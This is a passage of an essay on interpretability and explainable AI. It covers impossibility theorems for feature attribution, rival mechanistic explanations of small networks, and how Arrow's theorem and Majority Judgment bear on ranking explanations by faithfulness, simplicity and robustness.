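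Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured a similar trade-off. They turn an explanation of a model's mechanism into a proof that the model achieves at least a certain accuracy, and judge the proof by its length and by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real one. Running the model on every possible input gives an exact guarantee, but the proof is very long. A proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short but useless. An explanation can shorten a proof by, for instance, showing that many cases are alike and need not be checked separately. But the real parameters never match the explanation exactly, and the proof has to assume that the differences reduce accuracy as much as they possibly could, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

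Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that they had trained to find the largest number in a list. They wrote 102 proof strategies and checked that the proofs carried over to 151 random seeds and four list lengths. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding led to tighter guarantees. The main difficulty was that errors with no structure compound. For a given level of understanding, shortening a proof loosens its guarantee, but a better explanation can make the proof shorter and the guarantee tighter.

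### What the impossibility theorems prove

In some cases researchers have proved that no explanation can have two desirable properties at once. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider attributions that are complete and linear. "Complete" has a different meaning here than it does for circuits. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline:

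Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − 𝔼[*f*(*X*)]

A feature attribution method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

Suppose someone wants to know whether the approval score rises or falls with income near the applicant's own income, and sees only the attribution. They use some rule to decide between the two hypotheses. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all the models where the first hypothesis is true, that it accepts the first hypothesis. Its sensitivity is the corresponding figure for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

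specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case no rule based on the attribution is better than guessing.

The idea behind the proof is simple when only income affects the output, because linearity and completeness then fix income's score at *f*(*x*) − 𝔼[*f*(*X*)]. Suppose two models both give the applicant an approval score of 0.4, but near the applicant's income, one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. We can adjust both models' outputs for people with very different incomes until each model's average is 0.5. Income's score is then −0.1 for both models, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

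The theorem's two main assumptions are that the baseline includes some inputs outside the neighbourhood the question is about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the adjusted ones. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP is misleading about any particular lender's model.

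Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at determining whether to raise or lower a feature and whether small changes to it mattered. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing. The plain gradient provably shows whether sufficiently small changes to a feature matter. So completeness and linearity conflict with usefulness for this kind of question, and other kinds of attribution may avoid the conflict. For someone who knows exactly what they want to find out, Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model many times.

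Fokkema and colleagues' theorem is about recourse, meaning changes that would get an applicant a better decision. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever an applicant could reach their goal by a change of at most a given size, the attribution points in the direction of such a change. They call it robust if it is continuous, meaning that it never jumps. They prove that for almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and robust. The proof relies on two mild assumptions, that some applicants have something to gain and that the range of possible inputs is wider than the largest change an applicant can make.

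A loan example shows why. Suppose a model refuses loans of between 4 and 6 years and approves shorter and longer ones, and applicants can change the length by at most 1.5 years. An applicant who asks for 4.2 years can only succeed by shortening the loan, so their attribution must be negative. One who asks for 5.8 years can only succeed by lengthening it, so theirs must be positive. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero for some length in between. An applicant who asks for that length could still get the loan by shortening or lengthening it, so an attribution of zero fails to give them recourse. Fokkema and colleagues make the same argument with the function *x*², so the problem doesn't require an unusual model.

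Counterfactual explanations are always recourse sensitive, so in this example they have to jump. Applicants asking for 4.9 and 5.1 years would get opposite advice. These jumps can't occur if the inputs the model approves form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two approved inputs is also approved. Linear models satisfy this condition, but more complicated ones often don't. Another solution Fokkema and colleagues suggest is to list several options instead of one, so that both applicants could read "shorten the loan to 4 years or lengthen it to 6". If the explanation can list only one option, they think recourse should take priority over robustness, since recourse is the explanation's purpose.

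A theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) applies to the simple formulas that LIME and similar methods fit. Let *d* be the largest error of the best available formula. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood of the applicant, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least *d*. In the proof, this second neighbourhood is the line from the applicant to the input where the explanation is most wrong.

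This proof works for any kind of model, but it shows only that no available formula is accurate in every neighbourhood when *d* is positive. If one of the formulas reproduces the model exactly, *d* is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. The second neighbourhood may also include people very unlike the applicant, so the theorem doesn't show that two neighbourhoods anyone would actually choose need different formulas.

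*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that what a local explanation reveals depends on which functions the model could be. If the model could be any polynomial, its gradient at one applicant reveals nothing about its decisions on any finite number of other applicants, because some polynomial has that gradient and makes any given set of decisions about them. If the gradient is bounded and can only change gradually, it does carry information about other inputs.

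### Conflicts that better methods could remove

If a theorem shows that two virtues conflict, no explanation can be best on both as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. There may still be a best explanation overall, because a monist can propose a formula for trading one virtue against the other, but which explanation comes first will depend on the formula's weights.

A conflict that researchers have seen only in existing methods is much weaker evidence. For example, five attribution methods did no better than guessing in the experiments on images, but the theorem covers only two of them. Someone could still invent an attribution for images that looks complicated but is useful. Subhash and colleagues also point out that some methods' explanations change faster than the model does. Smoothing away that excess need not make them less faithful, whereas the jump in slope at $40,000 is part of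 the model, and no method can smooth it away without making the explanation less faithful.

Faithfulness and simplicity provably conflict for any model that no short surrogate reproduces, but the trade-off people observe may be worse than necessary. Finding the best surrogate of each length can take too much computation, so a longer list of rules may be more faithful only because nobody has found the best short one.

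### Two explanations of group multiplication

Explanations can also tie on faithfulness, sometimes only because the test is coarse. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that weights two features by 0.7 and 0.3. Several common metrics compare an attribution's scores with these weights only by sign and order, so attributions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) tie. A metric that used the size of the scores could separate them.

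Another case is a dispute about networks that learn to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same result as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call this set of rearrangements a group and call combining them multiplication. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both in turn.

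Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and concluded instead that each neuron is associated with a set of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place. On their account, if the correct answer is outside a neuron's set, the neuron makes the network more confident in the answers outside that set.

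Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and the network has neurons for every pair of these vectors. In the main example, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this structure if and only if they have both properties the earlier teams observed. The teams' observations were therefore compatible, but the mechanisms they inferred conflicted. Both accounts were also incomplete, since Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues' account left many of the network's weights undetermined.

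The new explanation also accounts for a finding that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the first kind needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100, because their smallest sets contain 5 and 10 vectors.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs like those of Gross and colleagues and applying the proofs to 100 networks. Checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds and gave the exact accuracy. The proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but no more than 0% for most of the rest. The proof based on Stander and colleagues' account never guaranteed more than 0%.

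Wu and colleagues found that the mechanism was different in many of the networks where the new proof failed. They therefore claim to understand only about half the networks, whereas all of them had the properties that the earlier teams observed. A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation than a successful one is for it, because the failed proof may have relied on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

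Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the account couldn't fit, and the results went in the same direction. So these interventions could not have distinguished a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

This case gives monists some encouragement. Two explanations seemed tied, and further work produced a third that was better than both, at least for half the networks. But this happened because researchers found new structure and tested it more strictly, not because they asked which of the two original explanations was simpler or more unified.

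### Tens of thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Méloux and colleagues looked for ties systematically by training networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly with everything else removed.

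They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. There is often more than one way to do this. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its value can be 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts both 1 and 2 as "on" will read the neuron as OR, and someone who counts only 2 will read it as AND. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

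Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite strategy, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Their test, interchange intervention accuracy, measures how often the algorithm and the network give the same output after corresponding interventions. They tested only two algorithms for XOR but found 159 perfect-scoring ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons. These included matches for both algorithms, so the test didn't show which one the network used.

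As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. But networks had fewer explanations when they had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Large language models have far more neurons than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would dominate.

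The totals may overstate the problem. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one superfluous connection. The first strategy also tested only whether circuits were faithful, and requiring completeness as well might have ruled out many of them. But the second strategy did use interventions and still left ties. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to networks with a handful of neurons.

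They consider the reply that none of this matters if the explanations all predict and control the network equally well. Physicists, for example, are content with two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. This is a good reply for someone who only wants useful explanations, provided the explanations are equally useful. It doesn't help someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

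### A tie that no symmetric preference can break

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a proof that other virtues can't always break ties. In the lending network with the duplicate neurons A and B, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce every decision. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}.

Swapping the two neurons leaves the network exactly the same but turns {A} into {B}. A preference is symmetric if swapping the neurons makes no difference to it, so the two circuits tie under any symmetric preference. Simplicity and unification are symmetric, and so is any weighted combination of symmetric virtues. Only a preference that depends on which neuron is called A could break the tie, and that would be arbitrary.

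New evidence can show that the circuits {A} and {B} are both wrong. Suppose an investigator forces A on for an applicant whose debt ratio is below the limit. The network refuses the loan, but {B} predicts an approval because it doesn't include A. Forcing B on shows that {A} is wrong in the same way. Only the circuit {A, B} predicts all of these results, and it is itself symmetric. So the symmetry prevents anyone from choosing between {A} and {B}, but there can still be a single best explanation.

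If at least one candidate explanation answers every question correctly, asking more questions can only reduce the number that do. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, because a duplicate pathway may be active only in some contexts. Until someone finds interventions that distinguish the tied explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

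Exact duplicates are probably rare in trained networks. If A and B had slightly different weights, one might be simpler by some measure, but that small difference would be a poor reason to believe that the network relies on A and not B. A lender that wanted to stop these refusals and believed that {A} was the whole mechanism might remove A and find that nothing changed.

### Other virtues as tie-breakers

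One way to rank explanations is by faithfulness first, using other virtues only to break ties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts virtues like those of Ayonrinde and Jaburi as legitimate tie-breakers, but adds that they don't always single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues similarly found that simplicity didn't do so in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is reason enough to dismiss a completely different explanation.

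Using a tie-breaker can also lead to the wrong choice. An investigator who picks the simplest circuit before intervening on the lending network will reject {A, B}, which turns out to be the only correct one. This is a reason to look for further evidence before applying a tie-breaker, at least when the aim is to find out how the network works. If the aim is only to predict its ordinary decisions, {A} is shorter and just as good.

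Another problem is deciding what counts as a tie. Measured faithfulness is rarely identical to the last decimal place, so if only exact ties count, the other virtues will hardly ever matter. The obvious solution is to treat small differences as ties. Suppose a lender ignores differences of less than two percentage points and then prefers the shorter surrogate:

| Surrogate | Agreement with the model | Rules |
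|---|---|---|
| P | 92.8% | 20 |
| Q | 91.4% | 10 |
| R | 90.0% | 5 |

Q beats P because they tie on faithfulness and Q is shorter. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because P is 2.8 points more faithful. Each comparison seems reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so they do not give a complete ranking.

The lender can avoid the circle by sorting the surrogates into fixed bands of faithfulness. With bands of 90–92% and 92–94%, P is alone in the top band and ranks first. With bands of 89–91% and 91–93%, P and Q share the top band, and Q ranks first because it is shorter. The order now depends on where the bands are placed, and neither faithfulness nor simplicity gives a reason to put them in one place rather than another. If there is more than one tie-breaker, the virtues can also rank the tied explanations differently, and Arrow's theorem limits how those rankings can be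 combined into one.

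## Whether several rankings can be combined into one

Suppose the lender has ranked its explanations separately on faithfulness, simplicity and robustness. To combine these rankings into one overall order, it needs an aggregation rule. Kuhn claimed that scientists have "no neutral algorithm" for choosing between theories on criteria like these. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that "no algorithm" could mean either that there are many acceptable rules and no way to single out the right one, or that there is no acceptable rule at all.

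Kuhn thought there were many ways to combine criteria into one ranking. Two scientists could accept the same criteria, weight them differently, choose different theories, and both be rational. He also thought the criteria were ambiguous. Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in that its mathematics was more economical, for example, but predicting a planet's position took as much work with either. Okasha thinks this ambiguity is another form of the weighting problem, because anyone can split "simplicity" into two clearer criteria and then has to decide how much each one counts.

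Pluralists can accept several rules for combining the rankings, since each user can pick the one that suits their purpose. It would be much worse if no rule were acceptable, because even an applicant who knew exactly what they wanted from an explanation would have no good way to combine the separate rankings into one.

### A majority that goes in a circle

The most obvious rule is a majority vote, with each virtue as a voter. Take three new explanations, A, B and C:

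| Virtue | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Robustness | C | A | B |

Suppose three explanations, A, B and C, are compared on faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, and the one that does better on most of these virtues is placed higher. A beats B on faithfulness and robustness, B beats C on faithfulness and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and robustness. Majority rule then places A above B, B above C, and C above A, so it produces no ranking even though each virtue does so on its own. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785.

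Averaging the ranks avoids the circle. Here each explanation has an average rank of 2, so all three tie. However, averaging makes the order of two explanations depend on what else is in the comparison. Suppose an attribution is more faithful than a counterfactual, and the counterfactual is simpler. If only these two are compared, they tie at 1.5. Now add a surrogate that is less faithful than both and comes between them on simplicity. The attribution ranks first on faithfulness and third on simplicity, for an average of 2. The counterfactual ranks second and first, for an average of 1.5, so it wins. If the surrogate instead comes between them on faithfulness and last on simplicity, the attribution wins, though neither the attribution nor the counterfactual has changed. The mean ranks that DeepFaith reports have the same weakness, since they depend on which other methods its developers included.

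### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every voting rule has some defect of this kind. Okasha applies his theorem to theories by treating each criterion as a voter, and the same can be done with explanations and their virtues. The rule takes one ranking from each virtue (ties are allowed) and returns a complete ranking. Arrow's conditions become:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule returns a complete ranking however the virtues rank the explanations.
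- **Weak Pareto:** if every virtue ranks one explanation above another, so does the rule.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the rule's order for two explanations depends only on how each virtue orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single virtue always gets its way, in the sense that whenever it ranks one explanation above another, the rule does too.

If there are at least three explanations and a finite number of virtues, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting fails because it sometimes ranks the explanations in a circle, and averaging ranks violates independence.

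There is a short proof for two virtues if we also assume that the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats every pair of explanations alike. (Arrow's theorem doesn't need this assumption, but the proof without it is longer.) Suppose X is more faithful than Z, Z is simpler than X, and the rule puts X at least level with Z. By neutrality, whenever the two virtues conflict, the more faithful explanation will be at least level with the simpler one. Now let Y be any explanation less faithful than X, and imagine that Z comes between X and Y on faithfulness and above both on simplicity. Then:

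1. X is at least level with Z, because the virtues conflict over them.
2. Z is above Y, because both virtues put it there.
3. Therefore X is above Y.

This is true whether X or Y is simpler, and by independence Z's position doesn't affect how the rule orders X and Y. So the rule always puts the more faithful explanation first, which makes faithfulness a dictator. If the rule had put Z above X at the start, then by the same argument simplicity would have been the dictator.

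The theorem therefore supports the bleaker interpretation of "no algorithm" if all four conditions are reasonable and the rule can use only rankings. People have questioned both assumptions.

### Faithfulness as a dictator

Ranking explanations by faithfulness, and using other virtues such as simplicity and robustness only to break ties, satisfies the first three conditions. It violates non-dictatorship because a more faithful explanation always ranks higher, which makes faithfulness a dictator in Arrow's sense even though the other virtues can decide ties.

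A dictator is unacceptable in an election, but it may be reasonable for one virtue to settle every comparison. Okasha cites the philosopher Ernan McMullin's view that accuracy is an end in itself, while the other criteria matter only as signs of it. A monist who thinks the same of faithfulness can accept Arrow's theorem and reject the fourth condition, which rules out a dictator.

Okasha has two objections to this way out. The first is that somebody has to decide the order of the tie-breakers, and it is unclear, for example, whether simplicity should come before scope. The second, more important objection is that real data contain noise, and a theory that fits the noise will do worse on new data. A surrogate with a special clause for every awkward applicant would do worse for the same reason. But the lender can reduce this problem by testing the surrogate on new applications, so the second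 objection counts more against trusting one measurement of faithfulness than against putting faithfulness first.

The more basic problem is that even the smallest gain in faithfulness outweighs any loss on other criteria. Ignoring small differences would avoid this, but it can make the ranking circular, as it did with the surrogates P, Q and R.

Two other ways to avoid the theorem don't help much. The first is to compare only two candidates, since the theorem doesn't apply to pairs. Okasha notes that Kuhn's own examples tend to be pairs, such as oxygen against phlogiston. A lender choosing between LIME and SHAP could safely pick whichever does better on at least two of three virtues, but practitioners usually have more than two options. The second is to ask only for the best explanation instead of a full ranking, but similar impossibility results apply once the choices have to meet some reasonable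 requirements.

### Scores instead of rankings

A ranking shows that one explanation is more faithful than another but not by how much. The economist Amartya Sen showed that voting rules can avoid Arrow's theorem if they replace ranks with numbers that can be compared between voters to some degree. Okasha thinks this is the most promising way to avoid the theorem when ranking theories.

The invented scores for the refused applicant's explanations show what kind of comparison is needed. The attribution had 8 for faithfulness and 5 for simplicity, and the counterfactual had 6 and 9. One could add the two scores or multiply them:

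| Simplicity scale | Sum: attribution | Sum: counterfactual | Product: attribution | Product: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | **15** | 40 | **54** |
| Divided by 10 | **8.5** | 6.9 | 4 | **5.4** |
| Increased by 10 | 23 | **25** | **120** | 114 |

Adding scores makes sense only if a point of simplicity and a point of faithfulness are comparable amounts, because dividing all the simplicity scores by 10 can reverse the order of the sums. Multiplying scores doesn't require this, since the division leaves the order of the products unchanged. But it does require each scale to have a real zero, because adding 10 to all the simplicity scores can reverse the order of the products, though not of the sums. With real zeros, percentage gains on one virtue can be compared with percentage losses on the other, and if no score is negative, this is enough to satisfy Arrow's other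 conditions. Bayesian reasoning multiplies scores when it ranks theories by their prior probability times the probability they give to the evidence.

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that the virtues usually supply such numbers. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but when biologists debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had any parameters to count. Fruitfulness seems to allow only a ranking. Even where numbers exist, they may be conventional. Statisticians often measure fit by adding up the squares of a model's errors, but they could have used fourth powers. Stegenga also thinks the Bayesian example only moves the problem to the prior probability. If simplicity, scope and fruitfulness determine a theory's prior probability, some rule has to combine them, and Arrow's conditions apply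 to that rule as well.

In his reply, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) agrees that richer information is available only in some cases. But he corrects Stegenga's claim that two virtues must share a scale to be comparable, since percentage changes can be compared even when each virtue has its own scale. He also says he used the Bayesian example to show that the escape is possible, not to defend Kuhn's particular list.

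Measuring a virtue with a number doesn't guarantee a meaningful scale. This limits the advantage that explanations of machine learning models may seem to have over theories, which is that researchers already measure most of the explanations' virtues with numbers. For example, the surrogate with 2 rules matches the model on 88% of applications, and the one with 20 rules matches it on 97%. Because fewer rules are better, the lender has to convert the number of rules into a simplicity score before multiplying it by the match rate. If the score is 1 divided by the number of rules, the products are 0.44 and 0.05, so the short surrogate ranks far higher. If the score is the number of rules saved out of a possible 1,000, the products are 878 and 951, so the long one ranks higher. Both conversions rank the surrogates the same way on simplicity, and both have a zero. Stegenga's point about squares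 and fourth powers also applies directly to infidelity, which squares its errors.

Even when the scales are meaningful, many formulas remain acceptable. Cubing the faithfulness score before multiplying meets the same conditions as the plain product, but it reverses the order of the two explanations, giving 2,560 for the attribution and 1,944 for the counterfactual. Okasha draws the same conclusion about theories. Adding information avoids Arrow's problem but leads to Kuhn's, in which many rules are acceptable and there is no way to choose between them. This favors pluralists, because users can have coherent rankings and the conditions that make a ranking coherent don't determine the weights.

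### Rankings that could never occur

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues against the condition of unrestricted domain. A theory could not have been simpler than it is, whereas a voter could have preferred another candidate, so a rule required to handle every possible ranking on simplicity must handle cases that can't arise. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties, so two criteria give more than 2.2 billion combinations. In Morreau's small artificial example, at most 511 of these can occur, one for each possible set of data.

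The same is true of explanations. A surrogate with 2 rules always has fewer than one with 20, but its faithfulness depends on the model it is supposed to describe.

Okasha accepts this criticism but replies that it doesn't remove the threat. Mathematicians have shown that many smaller collections of rankings lead to the same impossibility, so Morreau would need to show that an acceptable rule exists for the cases that can occur. Okasha reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark. If there are two criteria, one of them fixed, and neither produces ties, an acceptable rule can exist. But among any three theories, a single criterion will always decide the order of at least one pair. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* cites later work by Nguyen (2019) for the point that Morreau's restriction allows acceptable rules.

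Such a rule is easy to construct. Suppose a lender has three fixed surrogates, with 2, 10 and 20 rules, and its model changes from year to year. The ranking rule puts the 20-rule surrogate last and orders the other two by faithfulness. This always gives a complete ranking. It satisfies weak Pareto, because the 20-rule surrogate is never better than another on both virtues, and it satisfies independence. Neither virtue is a dictator, since the ranking follows simplicity in any comparison with the 20-rule surrogate and faithfulness in the other comparison. But the rule is not very attractive, because it keeps the 20-rule surrogate last even in a year when it is the only one that resembles the model at all.

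This rule also isn't neutral when the virtues conflict. It ranks the more faithful surrogate higher when comparing those with 2 and 10 rules, but the simpler one higher when comparing those with 10 and 20. The lender could justify this by saying that 20 rules are too many to read, but the lender would then be using the number of rules and not just the ranking.

Morreau proves that an impossibility returns for neutral rules if the possible cases are "rich". Any neutral rule that satisfies weak Pareto then has a dictator. The cases are rich if, for every way of ranking three alternatives on the criteria, some case contains three alternatives ranked that way, though not necessarily the same three each time. He leaves open whether the cases in real science are rich in this sense. He also thinks scientists may sometimes have good reason not to be neutral, because the right balance of fit and simplicity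 could differ between ecology and physics.

Surrogates probably vary enough that any order by simplicity can occur together with any order by faithfulness. For example, a badly chosen list of 20 rules can be less faithful than a good list of 2. People who compare explanation methods across hundreds of models also generally want one ranking rule that treats all the models alike. Morreau's objection is therefore more useful to a lender with three particular surrogates than to someone who wants a general ranking based on ranks alone.

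### Asking for less than a complete ranking

In *Rational theory choice*, Bradley (2013) responds to Okasha by arguing that a more nuanced view of what rationality demands avoids the conclusion that scientists can't choose rationally. He also argues that this view fits what Kuhn thought.

Pluralists have reason to weaken the demand for completeness. Suppose the lender ranks one explanation above another only if it dominates it. This rule works for any set of rankings, never produces a cycle, respects unanimity, ignores irrelevant alternatives and has no dictator. Its only failing is that it leaves many pairs unranked, such as the attribution and the counterfactual. Arrow's theorem is therefore a problem for monists, who want every pair of explanations ranked, but not for pluralists.

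*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* gives Newton's physics as an example of dominance, because it was better than its Cartesian rival on every virtue. Scientists could therefore agree on it however they weighted the virtues. Copernicus's theory had no such advantage at first, because it conflicted with the accepted view that the Earth doesn't move. Among explanations of models, dominance is least likely to help when a theorem shows that two virtues conflict.

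### Grades on a common scale

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes grading theories, a method between ranking them and scoring them with numbers. Scientists give each theory a grade, such as "Very Good" or "Fair", on each criterion, using the same list of grades throughout. The grades have an order, but they can't be added or averaged.

He shows that infinitely many rules can then satisfy a set of eight conditions that includes completeness, transitivity and a version of independence. One such rule converts the grades into points, but the points are arbitrary and a single mistaken grade always affects the total. To limit errors, he therefore adds the condition that exaggerating a criterion's grades shouldn't make any difference if the criterion disagrees with the overall order of two theories. No rule satisfies this condition for every pair of theories, but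 exactly one satisfies it for "polarised" pairs, where the higher a criterion grades one theory, the lower it grades the other.

This rule is called Majority Judgment. Each theory's overall grade is its median grade, and if two theories tie, the rule compares the grades on either side of the median. Suppose the scale runs from Excellent through Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor to Bad, and the three explanations that produced the majority circle have these invented grades:

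| Explanation | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Robustness | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Poor | Good | Good |
| B | Very Good | Very Good | Fair | Very Good |
| C | Fair | Fair | Very Good | Fair |

Each virtue still ranks the explanations as it did before, but there is no longer a circle. B comes first, then A, then C.

Comparing median grades works only if "Good" means the same for simplicity as for faithfulness. Suppose a stricter person grades simplicity and gives A, B and C Bad, Fair and Poor. The order on simplicity is unchanged, but B's median falls to Fair and A moves into first place. Okasha thought it odd to say that one theory's accuracy is less than another's simplicity, and a shared list of grades requires such comparisons. People do make them, for example when they review grant applications. But people grading explanations would need to agree on what earns a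 "Good" for simplicity before they see which explanation benefits.

Majority Judgment also does not take into account which virtue received which grade. An explanation graded Excellent for simplicity and robustness but Bad for faithfulness has a median grade of Excellent. The lender could prevent this by giving faithfulness more than half the total weight, but then the median would always be the faithfulness grade, and the other virtues would again affect little more than ties.

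The weights matter in Boyer-Kassem's own example too. An astronomer around 1600 might have graded Ptolemy's theory Good for accuracy, Good for consistency and Fair for simplicity, and Copernicus's theory Good, Bad and Very Good on the same criteria. Both medians are Good, and the tie goes to Ptolemy because his theory's grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. Boyer-Kassem's rule therefore makes Kuhn's claim more precise but doesn't refute it, since scientists with different weights can still reach different conclusions.

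If several people grade the same explanations, one must also choose the order in which to combine their grades. One can first find each person's median across the virtues and then take the median across people, or first find each virtue's median across people and then take the median across virtues. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three people, three virtues and two theories in which these procedures rank the theories in opposite orders. He recommends starting with each person, because people may interpret the virtues differently. Starting with each virtue, however, lets the group judge an explanation's simplicity or faithfulness as well as the explanation overall.

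### Circles and reversals in a real benchmark

The theorems show that problems can occur, but not how often they do. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in MMLU, a language model benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects. They ranked models rather than explanations, so their figures can't simply be transferred to explanations, but the problem of combining several metrics is the same. The HELM evaluation framework recorded each model's accuracy, speed and output length on every subject.

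In formal logic, they found the following circle:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects by searching through combinations of three metrics.

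As expected, when ranks were averaged, adding a model could change the order of the others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third out of 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of the others, moved Claude 3 Opus to fifth, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Reversals like this occurred in 44 subjects.

These figures show that both problems are easy to find, but they include any subject for which even one combination of models and metrics causes a problem. Gordienko and colleagues also checked 3,486 settings, each pairing a set of models with a set of metrics. Across all subjects in these settings, majority voting gave a transitive ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

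One reason is that the rankings are often single-peaked, meaning that the models can be placed along a line so that each metric has one best model and models further from it in either direction do worse. If the rankings are single-peaked and the number of metrics is odd, majority voting can't produce a cycle. With three models, the rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model is never ranked last. In both the formal logic example and the example with faithfulness, simplicity and robustness, every model is last on some metric.

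Gordienko and colleagues found single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 settings. The result depended heavily on which metrics they included. Rankings were single-peaked in all subjects for 411 of the 415 settings where every metric measured accuracy, but for only 1,015 of the 3,071 where at least one measured efficiency. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, majority voting gave a transitive ranking in about 81% of cases.

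Voting works best when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is when they disagree least. Explanatory virtues such as faithfulness and simplicity are different qualities, like accuracy and speed, rather than different measures of one quality. It is reasonable to expect more cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when explanations are ranked on several virtues than when they are ranked on several tests of faithfulness, but this needs to be tested.

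Adding more metrics of the same kind can also determine the result. In the document experiments by Saifullah and colleagues, nine of the 17 metrics measured faithfulness. Whenever those nine agreed, they would decide a majority vote of all 17, even though nobody had chosen to let faithfulness outweigh everything else. Stegenga observes that elections have a principled way of deciding who votes, but philosophers have no agreed list of virtues and can keep splitting the ones they have.

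When majority voting gives no complete ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On another benchmark, OpenML, voting gave a complete ranking for 40 of 80 datasets. Of the other 40, 21 had an overall winner, and 18 had no winner but had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. The same procedure could often give a lender one explanation, or a few to choose from, even when the virtues don't yield a complete ranking.

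### Weighted sums and distances from an ideal

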